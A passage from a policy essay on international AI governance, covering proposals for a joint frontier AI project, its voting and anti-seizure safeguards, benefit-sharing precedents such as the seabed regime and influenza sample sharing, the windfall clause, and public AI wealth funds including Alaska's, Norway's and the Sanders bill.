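The EU has mostly paid for shared computers rather than a shared lab. Juijn and colleagues cite €800 million over three years for AI equipment in its supercomputing programme, and a separate effort by 16 countries to train models in their own languages with a total of less than €100 million. Abecassis and colleagues report that the EU's commitments to AI computing exceeded €20 billion by late 2025, including planned "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each. Researchers and companies would use these centres for many separate projects, whereas training a frontier model takes a large number of chips working together for months.

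The nearest thing to a joint institute is the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which the European Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with just over €100 million. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could grow into the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it well. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* says the EU's initiatives fall far short of the large research centre Europe needs. The budget figures support this criticism, since the pilot has about a three-hundredth of what Juijn and colleagues thought necessary in 2024.

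### Why a leader would join

Middle powers have a reason to pool their resources, since none of them can reach the AI frontier alone. The leading companies are already there, and they are reluctant to share a prize valuable enough to race for.

Suppose a company expects a 55 percent chance of winning the race, like a lab in Gan's model that is a year ahead of two equal rivals. If the race ends in catastrophe with probability d, the company's expected share of the prize from racing is 0.55 × (1 − d). A merger that removed this risk and split the prize equally among the three would give it a third, which is better only if d is above 39 percent. A company that puts the risk at 10 percent would refuse. But if the merger gave it 55 percent of the shares, it would gain from joining at any level of risk. The shares in a merger therefore have to reflect who is ahead, just as Intelsat based its votes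 on each member's telephone traffic.

That calculation doesn't account for pride, distrust and disagreement about who is ahead. It also assumes that the alternative is to keep racing freely. Brundage suggests companies might join a project because they fear something worse, such as a government takeover or regulation that puts them out of business. He doesn't think the idea is ready for a decision, and he leaves open how companies would make money from what they built together.

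MacAskill lists several benefits for the American government. Partners would share the cost and contribute researchers. They could also guarantee supplies, since the world's most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. If the United States refused, those countries could threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China. This gives America's allies more bargaining power than they had over satellites, when the United States led in nearly all the technology. But MacAskill leaves Taiwan, which makes the chips, out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

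MacAskill acknowledges that such threats are far from anything governments now discuss. He expects attitudes to change if leaders come to believe AGI is close. That could happen quickly, though the last months before AGI would be a bad time to start negotiating.

The largest gap in the plan is China, which MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept as a founder. If China stayed out, the merger would end competition among American companies but not between the two countries. He would offer outsiders shares, trade and cheap access in exchange for giving up frontier training, and cut off AI-related trade with those that refuse. The Montreal Protocol also combined trade bans with help, but giving up CFCs did not leave a great power dependent on its main rival.

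### Who controls the only project

The most serious objection to merging the leading AI developers is that it could leave no rival to check the merged project. Whoever controlled that project might control the most powerful technology in the world, and could use it to rule without anyone else's consent. Both Brundage and MacAskill take this objection seriously.

The main protection in MacAskill's proposal is the voting system. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and could decide most questions alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block such a decision, and so could the United States by itself.

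The other protections are physical and are meant to stop the American government from taking over once AGI exists. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. The project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could put the weights back together.

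These measures would make a seizure harder but might not prevent one. When a model runs, its weights must be in a form the chips can use, and Brundage notes that the protected areas of today's chips are too small for a full-size model. A government with soldiers outside half the data centres could also try to copy their contents before anyone used a switch. And if each founder could use the switches alone, any of them could hold up the whole project in a dispute.

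Another weakness is that the nine founding countries have only about 9 percent of the world's population. MacAskill calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as the only arrangement the United States might accept. Brundage wants wider control. He would separate control over how the technology is used from where it is located, much as governments regulate an electricity monopoly and don't let it choose its customers. The public would have a say in the rules and the acceptable level of risk, and randomly chosen people would make some of the decisions.

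Whether a joint project concentrates power depends on what it replaces. It does if it replaces several private companies under strong regulation, and MacAskill names this as one of his main hesitations. But a joint project that needs six governments' agreement for its riskiest decisions is safer than a secret project run by one government. It could also be the safer choice if one government is about to take over the leading companies.

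### One project or several

Brundage argues for a single project because, if it were far ahead, its developers could stop for months to fix a safety problem without worrying that someone would overtake them, and a small group that neglected safety could not catch up. MacAskill agrees, and would fund training runs three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt in order to create that lead. This would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts because he thinks control over the final stages is worth more than extra time before them.

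The plan is risky because governments would accelerate first and only promise to slow down later. After spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get ahead, they may not want to pause. Even with no rivals, a single lab would count only its own losses from a catastrophe, so the public could reasonably want it to go more slowly than it would choose to.

Several projects could learn from each other's mistakes. If the only lab in the world chose the wrong way to align its models, no other team would be working on an alternative. Juijn and colleagues answer that today's companies largely copy one another, so having several of them produces less variety than it seems to. They propose that one institution back three to ten different lines of research. But its managers would still decide which ones to scale up, and nobody outside the institution would have the compute to prove them wrong.

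A common rule can slow companies down without merging them. In Gan's model, three labs under such a rule go no faster than one lab on its own, and customers would still have a choice of suppliers. Enforcement is difficult because someone has to check all three labs. A single project is easier to monitor, although inspectors would still have to look for secret projects.

Labs could also pool only part of their work. Brundage's first two steps are joint work on secure data centres and on safety research, including letting experts from rival companies test each other's models. Neither step requires a company to give up its lead. Safety research is the part of AI most like CERN's physics, because much of it can be published and others gain by using it. But joint safety research alone would leave the companies racing, and some might use what they learned to go faster.

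### Thieves and committees

A single project would be the most attractive target for spies in the world, but it would also be the only one to guard. If three companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27 percent. A joint project would be safer if its own risk was below that. Spreading its data centres over nine countries, with staff from all of them, would make it harder to keep the risk that low.

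The proposals differ in how much security they call for. The research organisation RAND ranks security on five levels, from stopping amateurs to stopping the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Brundage wants the fifth level before anyone pools methods for making models more capable. He would also divide up the secrets so that one defector couldn't take everything. Juijn and colleagues would keep most research open at the lowest two levels and protect sensitive work at the third or fourth, with the fifth as a later option. The fourth level is not enough against a determined great power, which is the most likely to steal a frontier model. Tapestry avoids the problem by giving every partner a copy of the shared model, which is reasonable only while that model isn't dangerous.

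Joint projects are also slow. Intelsat needed eight years from the first public commitment to global coverage, and its members spent four years negotiating and ratifying the 1973 terms. In Gan's model, the whole takeoff lasts 18 months. But the first Intelsat agreement came only two years after the American law that made it possible. The United States had negotiated with a small group of allies and left the hardest questions for later. MacAskill copies this approach by proposing a provisional treaty that members would replace within five years of AGI, or by 2045 at the latest.

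Designers of a joint lab can also keep governments out of its daily decisions. Petropoulos and colleagues would give programme directors the kind of freedom that American defence research agencies allow. Leicht would have each country appoint one senior official, with a small expert team, to deal with the lab, and would keep these officials and teams separate from the engineers.

Slow decisions matter far more to a project that is trying to catch up, which may never reach the frontier if it takes a year to approve a data centre. A merged project with no serious rivals has time for long arguments, and they might even help before a dangerous step. Brundage worries about a different kind of delay, in which a member with a secret project of its own uses its vote to hold the others back.

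### Should inspection come first?

Some critics regard the whole idea as a distraction. They argue that governments might fund a new lab to help Europe or the middle powers catch up, but that this would do little for safety. A merger of all the leading developers would help, but it seems out of reach. In the critics' view, the world needs a way to enforce limits, not another research institute, so governments should first agree on what no developer may do and then create an agency to inspect developers.

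The first half of this argument is strong. Nearly all the money and political support so far have gone to catching up. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a responsible lab would also give its members more influence in negotiations over AI rules, and might push others to compete on safety. That is possible, but members would gain that influence only if the lab reached the frontier, which would require joining the race.

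Inspection and joint development are only partly alternatives, though the second half treats them as such. The members of MacAskill's project would have to ban frontier training outside it, and someone would have to check whether anyone was breaking the ban. A joint project therefore needs inspectors at least as much as a treaty does. But their job would be easier, because any large training run outside the only authorised lab would be a violation. The Acheson–Lilienthal report made the same argument about nuclear plants.

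Much of the early work is the same for a shared lab and an inspection agency. Brundage's first step includes chips that report their location and carry unalterable identity numbers. An inspection agency would need those too, and governments can pay for them before deciding whether to share a lab.

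## Sharing benefits between countries: the seabed, virus samples and AI

CERN and Intelsat mainly served the countries that paid for them. Most countries will never help build a frontier model, but some proposals would give them access to the model or a share of its revenue, often in return for accepting safety rules. Governments have tried this kind of benefit-sharing with metals on the ocean floor and vaccines made from virus samples.

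### The common heritage of mankind

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the floor of the deep ocean should belong to all of humanity. Lumps of rock there, called nodules, are rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, and Pardo feared that the few countries able to reach them would take them all. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned his idea into law. No state may claim any part of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and countries must equitably share the financial benefits of mining it (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, 2026, *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*).

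The International Seabed Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, has more than 170 members. It issues contracts for exploring the seabed and would also license mining. A company seeking to explore for nodules proposes an area big enough for two mines and divides it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority lets the company explore one part and reserves the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a planned public company that would mine on humanity's behalf. The company doesn't know which part it will get, so it has a reason to divide the area fairly. The Authority also gets a surveyed site without paying for the survey.

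The original terms were more generous to the Enterprise. Members were to finance its first mine, and mining companies had to supply it with their technology at a fair price if it couldn't buy the equipment elsewhere. President Reagan refused to sign the convention, partly because of this forced transfer, and most other industrial countries didn't ratify it either. By late 1993 sixty countries had ratified, enough to bring the convention into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries that couldn't mine the deep sea.

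Negotiators therefore rewrote the seabed rules before they took effect. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* overrides the convention's seabed provisions wherever the two conflict. Under the agreement, the Enterprise and developing countries have to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they can't get it, the Authority can only ask mining companies and their governments to help. The agreement also dropped members' duty to finance the first mine and the production limits that would have protected mines on land.

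Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined within a few years. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention. When members elected Italy to the Authority's council in July 2026, they agreed that Italy would give up its seat if the United States joined.

### No metal and no money

Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so there are no royalties to share. The main benefit for developing countries so far has been training, which companies and agencies with exploration contracts must provide. According to Tsioumanis and colleagues, the fund that would distribute royalties is still a concept note, and the Enterprise has an interim director-general but has no mining operation.

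The Authority has been writing its mining rules since 2014 and will continue in March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The delay is partly deliberate, because 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about the damage mining would do.

Even successful mining might earn the Authority "little money", as one delegate said in July. If a mine sold $2 billion of metal a year and paid a 5 percent royalty, the Authority would receive $100 million a year, or just over one cent for each person on Earth. Countries with mines on land would want some of that as compensation for lost sales.

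The reserved sites did attract a company, but not the one planned in the convention. Nauru and Tonga, two Pacific island states, sponsored contracts to explore reserved sites, and a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, now owns both businesses that hold those contracts. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make seabed mining easier, including in international waters (EJIL: Talk!, *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, 2026). The Metals Company then applied for American permits through another subsidiary. Applications made outside the convention now overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved sites, an area almost as large as Austria.

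The United States argues that it never joined the convention and that seabed mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas. France and many other members consider any mining outside the Authority's rules illegal. The American ocean agency has certified the company's application to explore, a step towards a licence, and conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected decisions on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). That month the United States also auctioned seabed leases near American Samoa (Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining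 leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026)), but these are a separate matter because they lie in American waters.

The Authority has done little to stop The Metals Company. In July 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether the company was still honouring its contracts. Two of the company's subsidiaries challenged the inquiry before the Law of the Sea tribunal, which ruled a year later that the inquiry could continue if it respected their right to a fair procedure. The same month, the Authority's council extended one subsidiary's contract by five years. The company can therefore keep its rights under the Authority while it seeks American permission to mine many of the same areas.

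With an American permit, the company could start mining sooner and, on the American view of the law, would owe the Authority nothing. Under the convention, members must not recognise claims to minerals taken outside its rules, but there is no trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's. If members refused to refine or buy the metals, the permit would be worth much less.

### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

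Developing countries had little to bargain with over the seabed, but they did have influenza samples that vaccine makers needed. Influenza viruses change constantly, so a good vaccine requires recent samples. For decades, laboratories around the world sent samples for free to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed suitable strains on to companies, also for free.

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than in any other country. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia expected richer countries to buy up the doses if a pandemic began. Its refusal endangered everyone, Indonesians included, because scientists elsewhere could no longer track how the virus was changing. But it led WHO members to negotiate, and in 2011, after four years of talks, they adopted the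 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

Participating countries share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that receive the samples sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating a share of its pandemic vaccine (normally 10 percent), selling a similar share to WHO at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the sample-sharing network together pay about $28 million a year, half of its running costs. WHO spends most of this on helping poorer countries prepare for a pandemic and keeps the rest for use during one.

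Companies have largely kept up the payments, which are small compared with their vaccine sales and help to keep new samples coming. Nobody knows whether they would deliver the vaccines, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011.

Vaccine sharing fell short in both the 2009 flu pandemic and the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2009, rich countries had ordered most of the vaccine in advance. The United States promised to donate 10 percent of its supply, then decided to vaccinate Americans at high risk first. COVAX, an international programme for COVID-19 vaccines, planned to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. One reason was that India held back exports from COVAX's main supplier during its own outbreak, which it could do because COVAX's contract with the manufacturer didn't bind the Indian government.

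### The pandemic agreement

On 20 May 2025 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which would extend this exchange to other dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produced them, and would donate at least half of that share. But countries can't ratify the agreement until they adopt an annex on how the exchange will work.

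Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex on sharing virus samples, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival plans from the African Group and the European Union. Both plans include binding contracts, but they differ over who should hold the samples and genetic data and when a company's duty to share should begin. More than 80 countries have proposed complete draft contracts for the annex. Other countries would include only minimum terms in it and let WHO negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

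Ramakrishnan (2026) reported that negotiations were moving slowly in September and that delegates saw no reason to rush (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, member states repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Withholding a virus may also give a country less power than it seems. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, notes that companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, and that it may be impractical to prove which sample or genetic sequence a company used. Love proposes that governments impose the duty to share benefits when they authorise a product for sale. This would be easier to enforce, but it would shift power from countries with the samples to countries with large markets, which would have to use it for the benefit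 of others.

Countries whose people's writing helped train AI models are in an even weaker position than Indonesia was, because they can't withhold text that developers have already copied.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that no company has ever earned them. This proposal doesn't depend on the recipients having anything to withhold. The promise costs a company little when it is made, because such profits are unlikely and nobody knows who will earn them.

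Suppose the world economy produces $120 trillion a year. A company pays nothing on profits up to $120 billion, which is 0.1 percent of that amount. It pays 1 percent on profits between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, 20 percent on those between $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion, and 50 percent on anything more. O'Keefe and colleagues use similar rates as an illustration. A company with profits of $3 trillion would pay $10.8 billion on the second band and $360 billion on the third.

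| Annual profit | Payment | Share of profit | Payment per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | 0.9% | $1 |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | 12.4% | $45 |
| $20 trillion | $6.2 trillion | 31% | $750 |

The company could sign a contract with a foundation that would distribute the money and could sue if the company didn't pay. But companies can easily reduce the profits they report. A company could move its best model to a subsidiary that never signed, or spend all its income on chips and report no profit. A charge on revenue would be harder to avoid, but it would also apply to companies that were losing money. Investors may prefer a rival that has made no such promise. A company earning $3 trillion a year would also have enormous influence over the government whose courts would have to enforce the contract.

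### Would a promised share slow the race?

If the company that wins the AI race has to share its profits, winning is worth less and companies have less reason to hurry. In the pasture example, a flat charge on every herder's profit left the size of the herd unchanged. A windfall clause can still reduce the incentive to hurry because only the winner is likely to pay much.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a windfall clause would weaken the incentive to race. In the model, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it removes at least 8.25 percent of hazard. A clause that took 12.4 percent of the prize, as it would from a profit of $3 trillion, would lower that threshold only to about 7.8 percent. Taking half the prize would lower it to 5.75 percent. Dividing that half equally among the three labs, instead of giving it to the public, would lower it to 4.5 percent, because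 the losing labs would also receive money. Under a common rule the threshold is 0.25 percent, so a windfall clause at these rates would hardly slow the labs down.

Between two countries, promising the loser a large enough share could remove the advantage of going first. In Tan's example, the prize is worth 30 and has an 80 percent chance of materialising, so its expected value is 24. The leader pays 10 to develop the system. If the winner gives the loser a share s, going first is worth 24(1 − s) − 10 and waiting is worth 24s, leaving out the loss from a catastrophe, which is the same either way. The two are equal when s is about 29 percent. If each country expects any winner to pay only half of what it promised, the promised share has to be about 58 percent.

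Money also doesn't address what a great power may fear most about losing: a rival with far stronger armed forces. The rival could stop paying whenever it liked, and the loser would be too weak to prevent it. Revenue-sharing therefore seems better suited to companies and friendly countries than to the United States and China.

### When the gains arrive

There is generally reason to doubt promises about future wealth, because they are easy to make before the wealth exists, and by the time it does, the party that has to pay has become much more powerful.

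The seabed is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because most of the industrial countries that got the terms rewritten before any metal reached the surface had never accepted the original ones. OpenAI is a closer case. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and promised everything above the caps to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it abolished the caps and gave the non-profit about 26 percent of the company's shares, with a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold.

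If OpenAI is only moderately successful, this may well be a better deal for the non-profit, since investors might never have reached their caps. But the caps were meant for a future in which AI made OpenAI extraordinarily rich, and in that case the non-profit will probably receive much less than it would have with the caps.

The flu payments and the ozone fund show that companies and governments can keep such promises for decades. In both cases the payments were modest and regular, and the payers still needed the recipients' cooperation. A company that expects to need nobody's help after it builds AGI doesn't have that reason to pay. Recipients would be safer if they received something valuable, such as shares in the company, before the race ended.

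### Access in return for safety rules

Countries can also share AI itself. MacAskill would give states cheap, limited access to frontier models if they stopped training their own, and Belfield would supply advanced chips to countries that met international safety standards. Most countries can't afford to train frontier models today, so they would give up nothing by agreeing not to, and sharing these benefits with them would add little safety at first.

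Shared benefits might secure more in return later. If the compute needed for a given model fell by two-thirds every year, a training run that uses 32,000 chips today would need about 400 in four years. Dozens of countries could then build models that only a few companies can build now. An agreement made early would be cheaper, but a country could accept the benefits for four years and leave when it no longer needed them.

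So far, governments have agreed on much less. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists UN resolutions on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, a new scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. It also mentions a report by the UN secretary-general on voluntary ways to finance such help, and China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

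At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, governments, companies and foundations launched Current AI with an initial $400 million to support AI in the public interest. At the New Delhi summit a year later, more than 80 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration that encourages wider access to AI on voluntary terms. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked there for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries use AI.

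All of this is closer to aid than to a bargain. Countries don't have to accept safety rules to benefit, and no AI company has to contribute. The ozone fund, by contrast, came with obligations on both sides.

### Sharing AI without spreading its dangers

Access to AI can also help people do harm. Blomquist and colleagues describe a conflict between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of capabilities with military uses, made worse because some safety measures may require advanced AI. The nuclear bargain also risked spreading military capabilities, as India's 1974 test showed.

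With influenza, countries can largely separate the benefit from the danger. Live samples go to laboratories that can handle them safely, while vaccines can go to any clinic. Some AI tools, such as a program that only reads X-rays, are similar. But a general model that helps a doctor choose a treatment may also help someone make a biological weapon, and countries most want the general models.

The form of access therefore matters. Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off a user who keeps making them. Users can still train a cheaper model on the answers, however. Chips fall between these two cases in how much control the provider keeps. A government could seize chips on its own territory, so it is safer to give a country computing time in a data centre elsewhere.

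The power to cut off access makes sharing safer, but it also makes the promise of access less reliable. Foreign users lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. A country that had given up training its own frontier models would then have had none to use. Recipient countries could vote on when to withdraw access, much as developing countries help run the ozone fund. A vote would give them more reason to trust the offer, but a committee would take longer than a developer to stop a dangerous user.

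## Public shares in AI companies: Alaska, Norway and the Sanders bill

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public budget or to citizens. Alaska and Norway built theirs from oil revenue, and both have paid out for decades. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to create such a fund from shares in AI companies. Unlike a windfall clause, the bill would make the public an owner before most of the profits arrive.

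### How oil became a lasting income

Alaska owns the land above its largest oil field and charges companies for the oil. In 1969 it sold drilling rights there for $900 million, and the legislature spent the money within a few years. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to save at least 25 percent of future mineral royalties and similar income in the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to the ballot summary reproduced in Commonwealth North (2026). The state may invest this principal but not spend it. The fund's earnings go into a separate reserve, which the legislature can spend.

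On 30 June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, about $124,000 for every Alaskan, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). In the preceding year it received $535 million in mineral royalties and earned $8.2 billion on its investments. State law caps each year's withdrawal at 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years, so that a bad year on the stock market does not abruptly cut the money available for the state budget. The withdrawal now supplies more than 66 percent of the state's general revenue, according to the corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

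Norway collects most of the profit from its oil and gas through taxes and direct ownership of fields. Since 1996 it has put the surplus into a fund that invests only abroad. The fund's portfolio includes almost 9,000 companies, according to AmCham Norway's *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund returns 5.8% amid AI optimism*. European Pensions' *Norway’s GPFG returns record high 9.4% on its investments in H1 2026* (2026) put the fund's value at 22,683 billion kroner in mid-2026, which is more than $2 trillion, or about 4 million kroner per Norwegian.

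Norway's government spends money from its fund on public services rather than sending citizens cheques. It tries to withdraw no more than about 3 percent of the fund a year, roughly the return it expects after inflation. For 2026 it proposed to spend 2.8 percent, enough to cover 26.8 percent of the budget, according to the Norwegian Government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*. The 3 percent rule is a political agreement, and a parliamentary majority could drop it.

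### The fight over Alaska's dividend

Since 1982 Alaska has paid part of the fund's earnings to its residents, including children. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, hoped that people who received a yearly cheque would defend the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it. The principal has survived, but the dividend has become one of the most bitter subjects in Alaskan politics, because the state could spend the same money on schools and other services.

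Until 2016, a formula in state law set the size of Alaska's dividend. That year, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature doesn't have to follow the formula. Legislators have since set the dividend in budget negotiations, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. For 2026 it is $1,200, including a $200 energy payment, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported that legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020.

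Alaska's 2025 dividend was $1,000, the smallest ever after inflation, although the governor had proposed about $3,900 (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). The $1,000 dividend cost $685 million, or 18 percent of that year's $3.8 billion withdrawal from the fund. A $3,900 dividend would have taken 70 percent, leaving about $1.1 billion for the rest of the state budget, less than the $1.4 billion cost of the education department alone.

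The fund's protection is also incomplete. The legislature is supposed to move some earnings into the principal each year to make up for inflation. It didn't approve the transfer of about $1.5 billion for the last financial year, so the money is still in the reserve, where a simple majority can spend it. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation wants a constitutional amendment to merge the two accounts and limit withdrawals from the combined fund.

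### Do people work less?

One worry about a yearly cheque for everyone is that people will stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). To estimate what would have happened in Alaska without the dividend, they took a weighted average of other states, choosing the weights so that it resembled Alaska before 1982. They then compared the two over the following decades.

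They found no effect on the share of people with jobs. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. Their explanation is that some people cut their hours, while others found work because Alaskans spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants.

This is decent evidence about a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year. It comes from a single state, and the dividend began during an oil boom, which makes it harder to find a good comparison. It does not show what people would do with a payment large enough to live on, which some expect AI to finance.

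### What the Sanders bill would do

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI, including AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Treasury would adjust the compute threshold every year as training methods improved. The bill would therefore cover many chip and robot makers as well as the frontier labs.

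Sanders describes the tax as a one-time 50 percent levy, payable in shares. Companies would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of each class. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion, and if its total value stayed the same, each old share would lose half its value. Founders often hold special shares with extra votes, and the fund would get as many of those as the founders have. A company that underpaid would face a penalty calculated as if the tax rate were 60 percent.

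Companies that mix AI with other business would have 90 days to separate the two, which is very little time to break up some of the largest companies in the world. Google's parent, Alphabet, could no longer own both a search engine and a frontier lab, but its lab, AI chips and AI data centres could stay together because they all count as AI. The separated AI business could not share directors or enter joint ventures with a company outside AI.

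A seven-member commission would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, with the Senate's consent. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five years and could not hold shares in the companies. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

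The commission would also put as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for doing so. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal, and it could usually pass one too because some private shareholders never vote.

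Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress.

### Where would $1,000 each come from?

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of the country's roughly 343 million people. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) presents this annual payment as monthly, which would cost $4.1 trillion a year and exhaust the fund in less than two years.

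The fund might not receive enough cash to make the projected payments. The bill prohibits payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from AI companies' dividends. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, since private shareholders would own the other half. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. When a reporter raised the problem, Sanders answered, "We will see what happens". Large American companies typically pay dividends of little more than 1 percent of their market value, and at 1 percent each person would get about $200.

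| Public stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the companies, at the Sanders valuation | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| The same, if valuations halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 |
| The same as the first row, but companies pay dividends of 1% | $7 trillion | $70 billion | $204 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
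| 5% of OpenAI alone, at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |

If valuations halved, the payout would also halve within about a year, because the bill averages the fund's value over only twelve months. With a five-year average like Alaska's, the payout would drop by only 10 percent, to about $920, when the first bad year entered the calculation. But the fund would then be paying out 9 percent of its current value, which it could not do for long without selling shares.

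Sanders's office says that if the companies lose value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. Anyone who relied on the payments would also lose money.

Congress would also have to approve the payments each year and could spend the money on housing or health care instead. If it gave citizens the same share of the withdrawal as Alaska did in 2025, each cheque would be about $184 in the scenario in the table's first row.

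### Smaller and voluntary stakes

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a public fund long before Sanders did. Altman wanted companies above a certain value to give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*). Adults would receive yearly payments in cash and shares. A fund that kept all the shares would own half of each company after about 27 years.

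OpenAI's April 2026 proposal was vaguer. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes its plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, with returns that could go directly to citizens. Governments and AI companies would work out together how to provide the starting money. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". A critic at Tech Policy Press called the paper "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals".

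Reports emerged in July that OpenAI had suggested that it and the other big American developers each put 5 percent of their shares into a fund like Alaska's. Quartz (2026) reported that this might need an act of Congress. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman had raised the idea with President Trump and spoken with Sanders, but none of the other companies had indicated that it would take part. Giving up 5 percent while rivals kept all their shares would be a small act of unilateral restraint, which is presumably why Altman wants them all to take part.

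Trump has spoken warmly of public shares in AI companies but has not committed to them. In June he said of the American public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In an interview that TIME published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalising the labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

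Sanders's model is the U.S. government's stake in Intel. The government acquired 9.9 percent of the chip maker for $8.9 billion in August 2025, and by May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Unlike the government in the Intel deal, Sanders's fund would not pay money for its shares.

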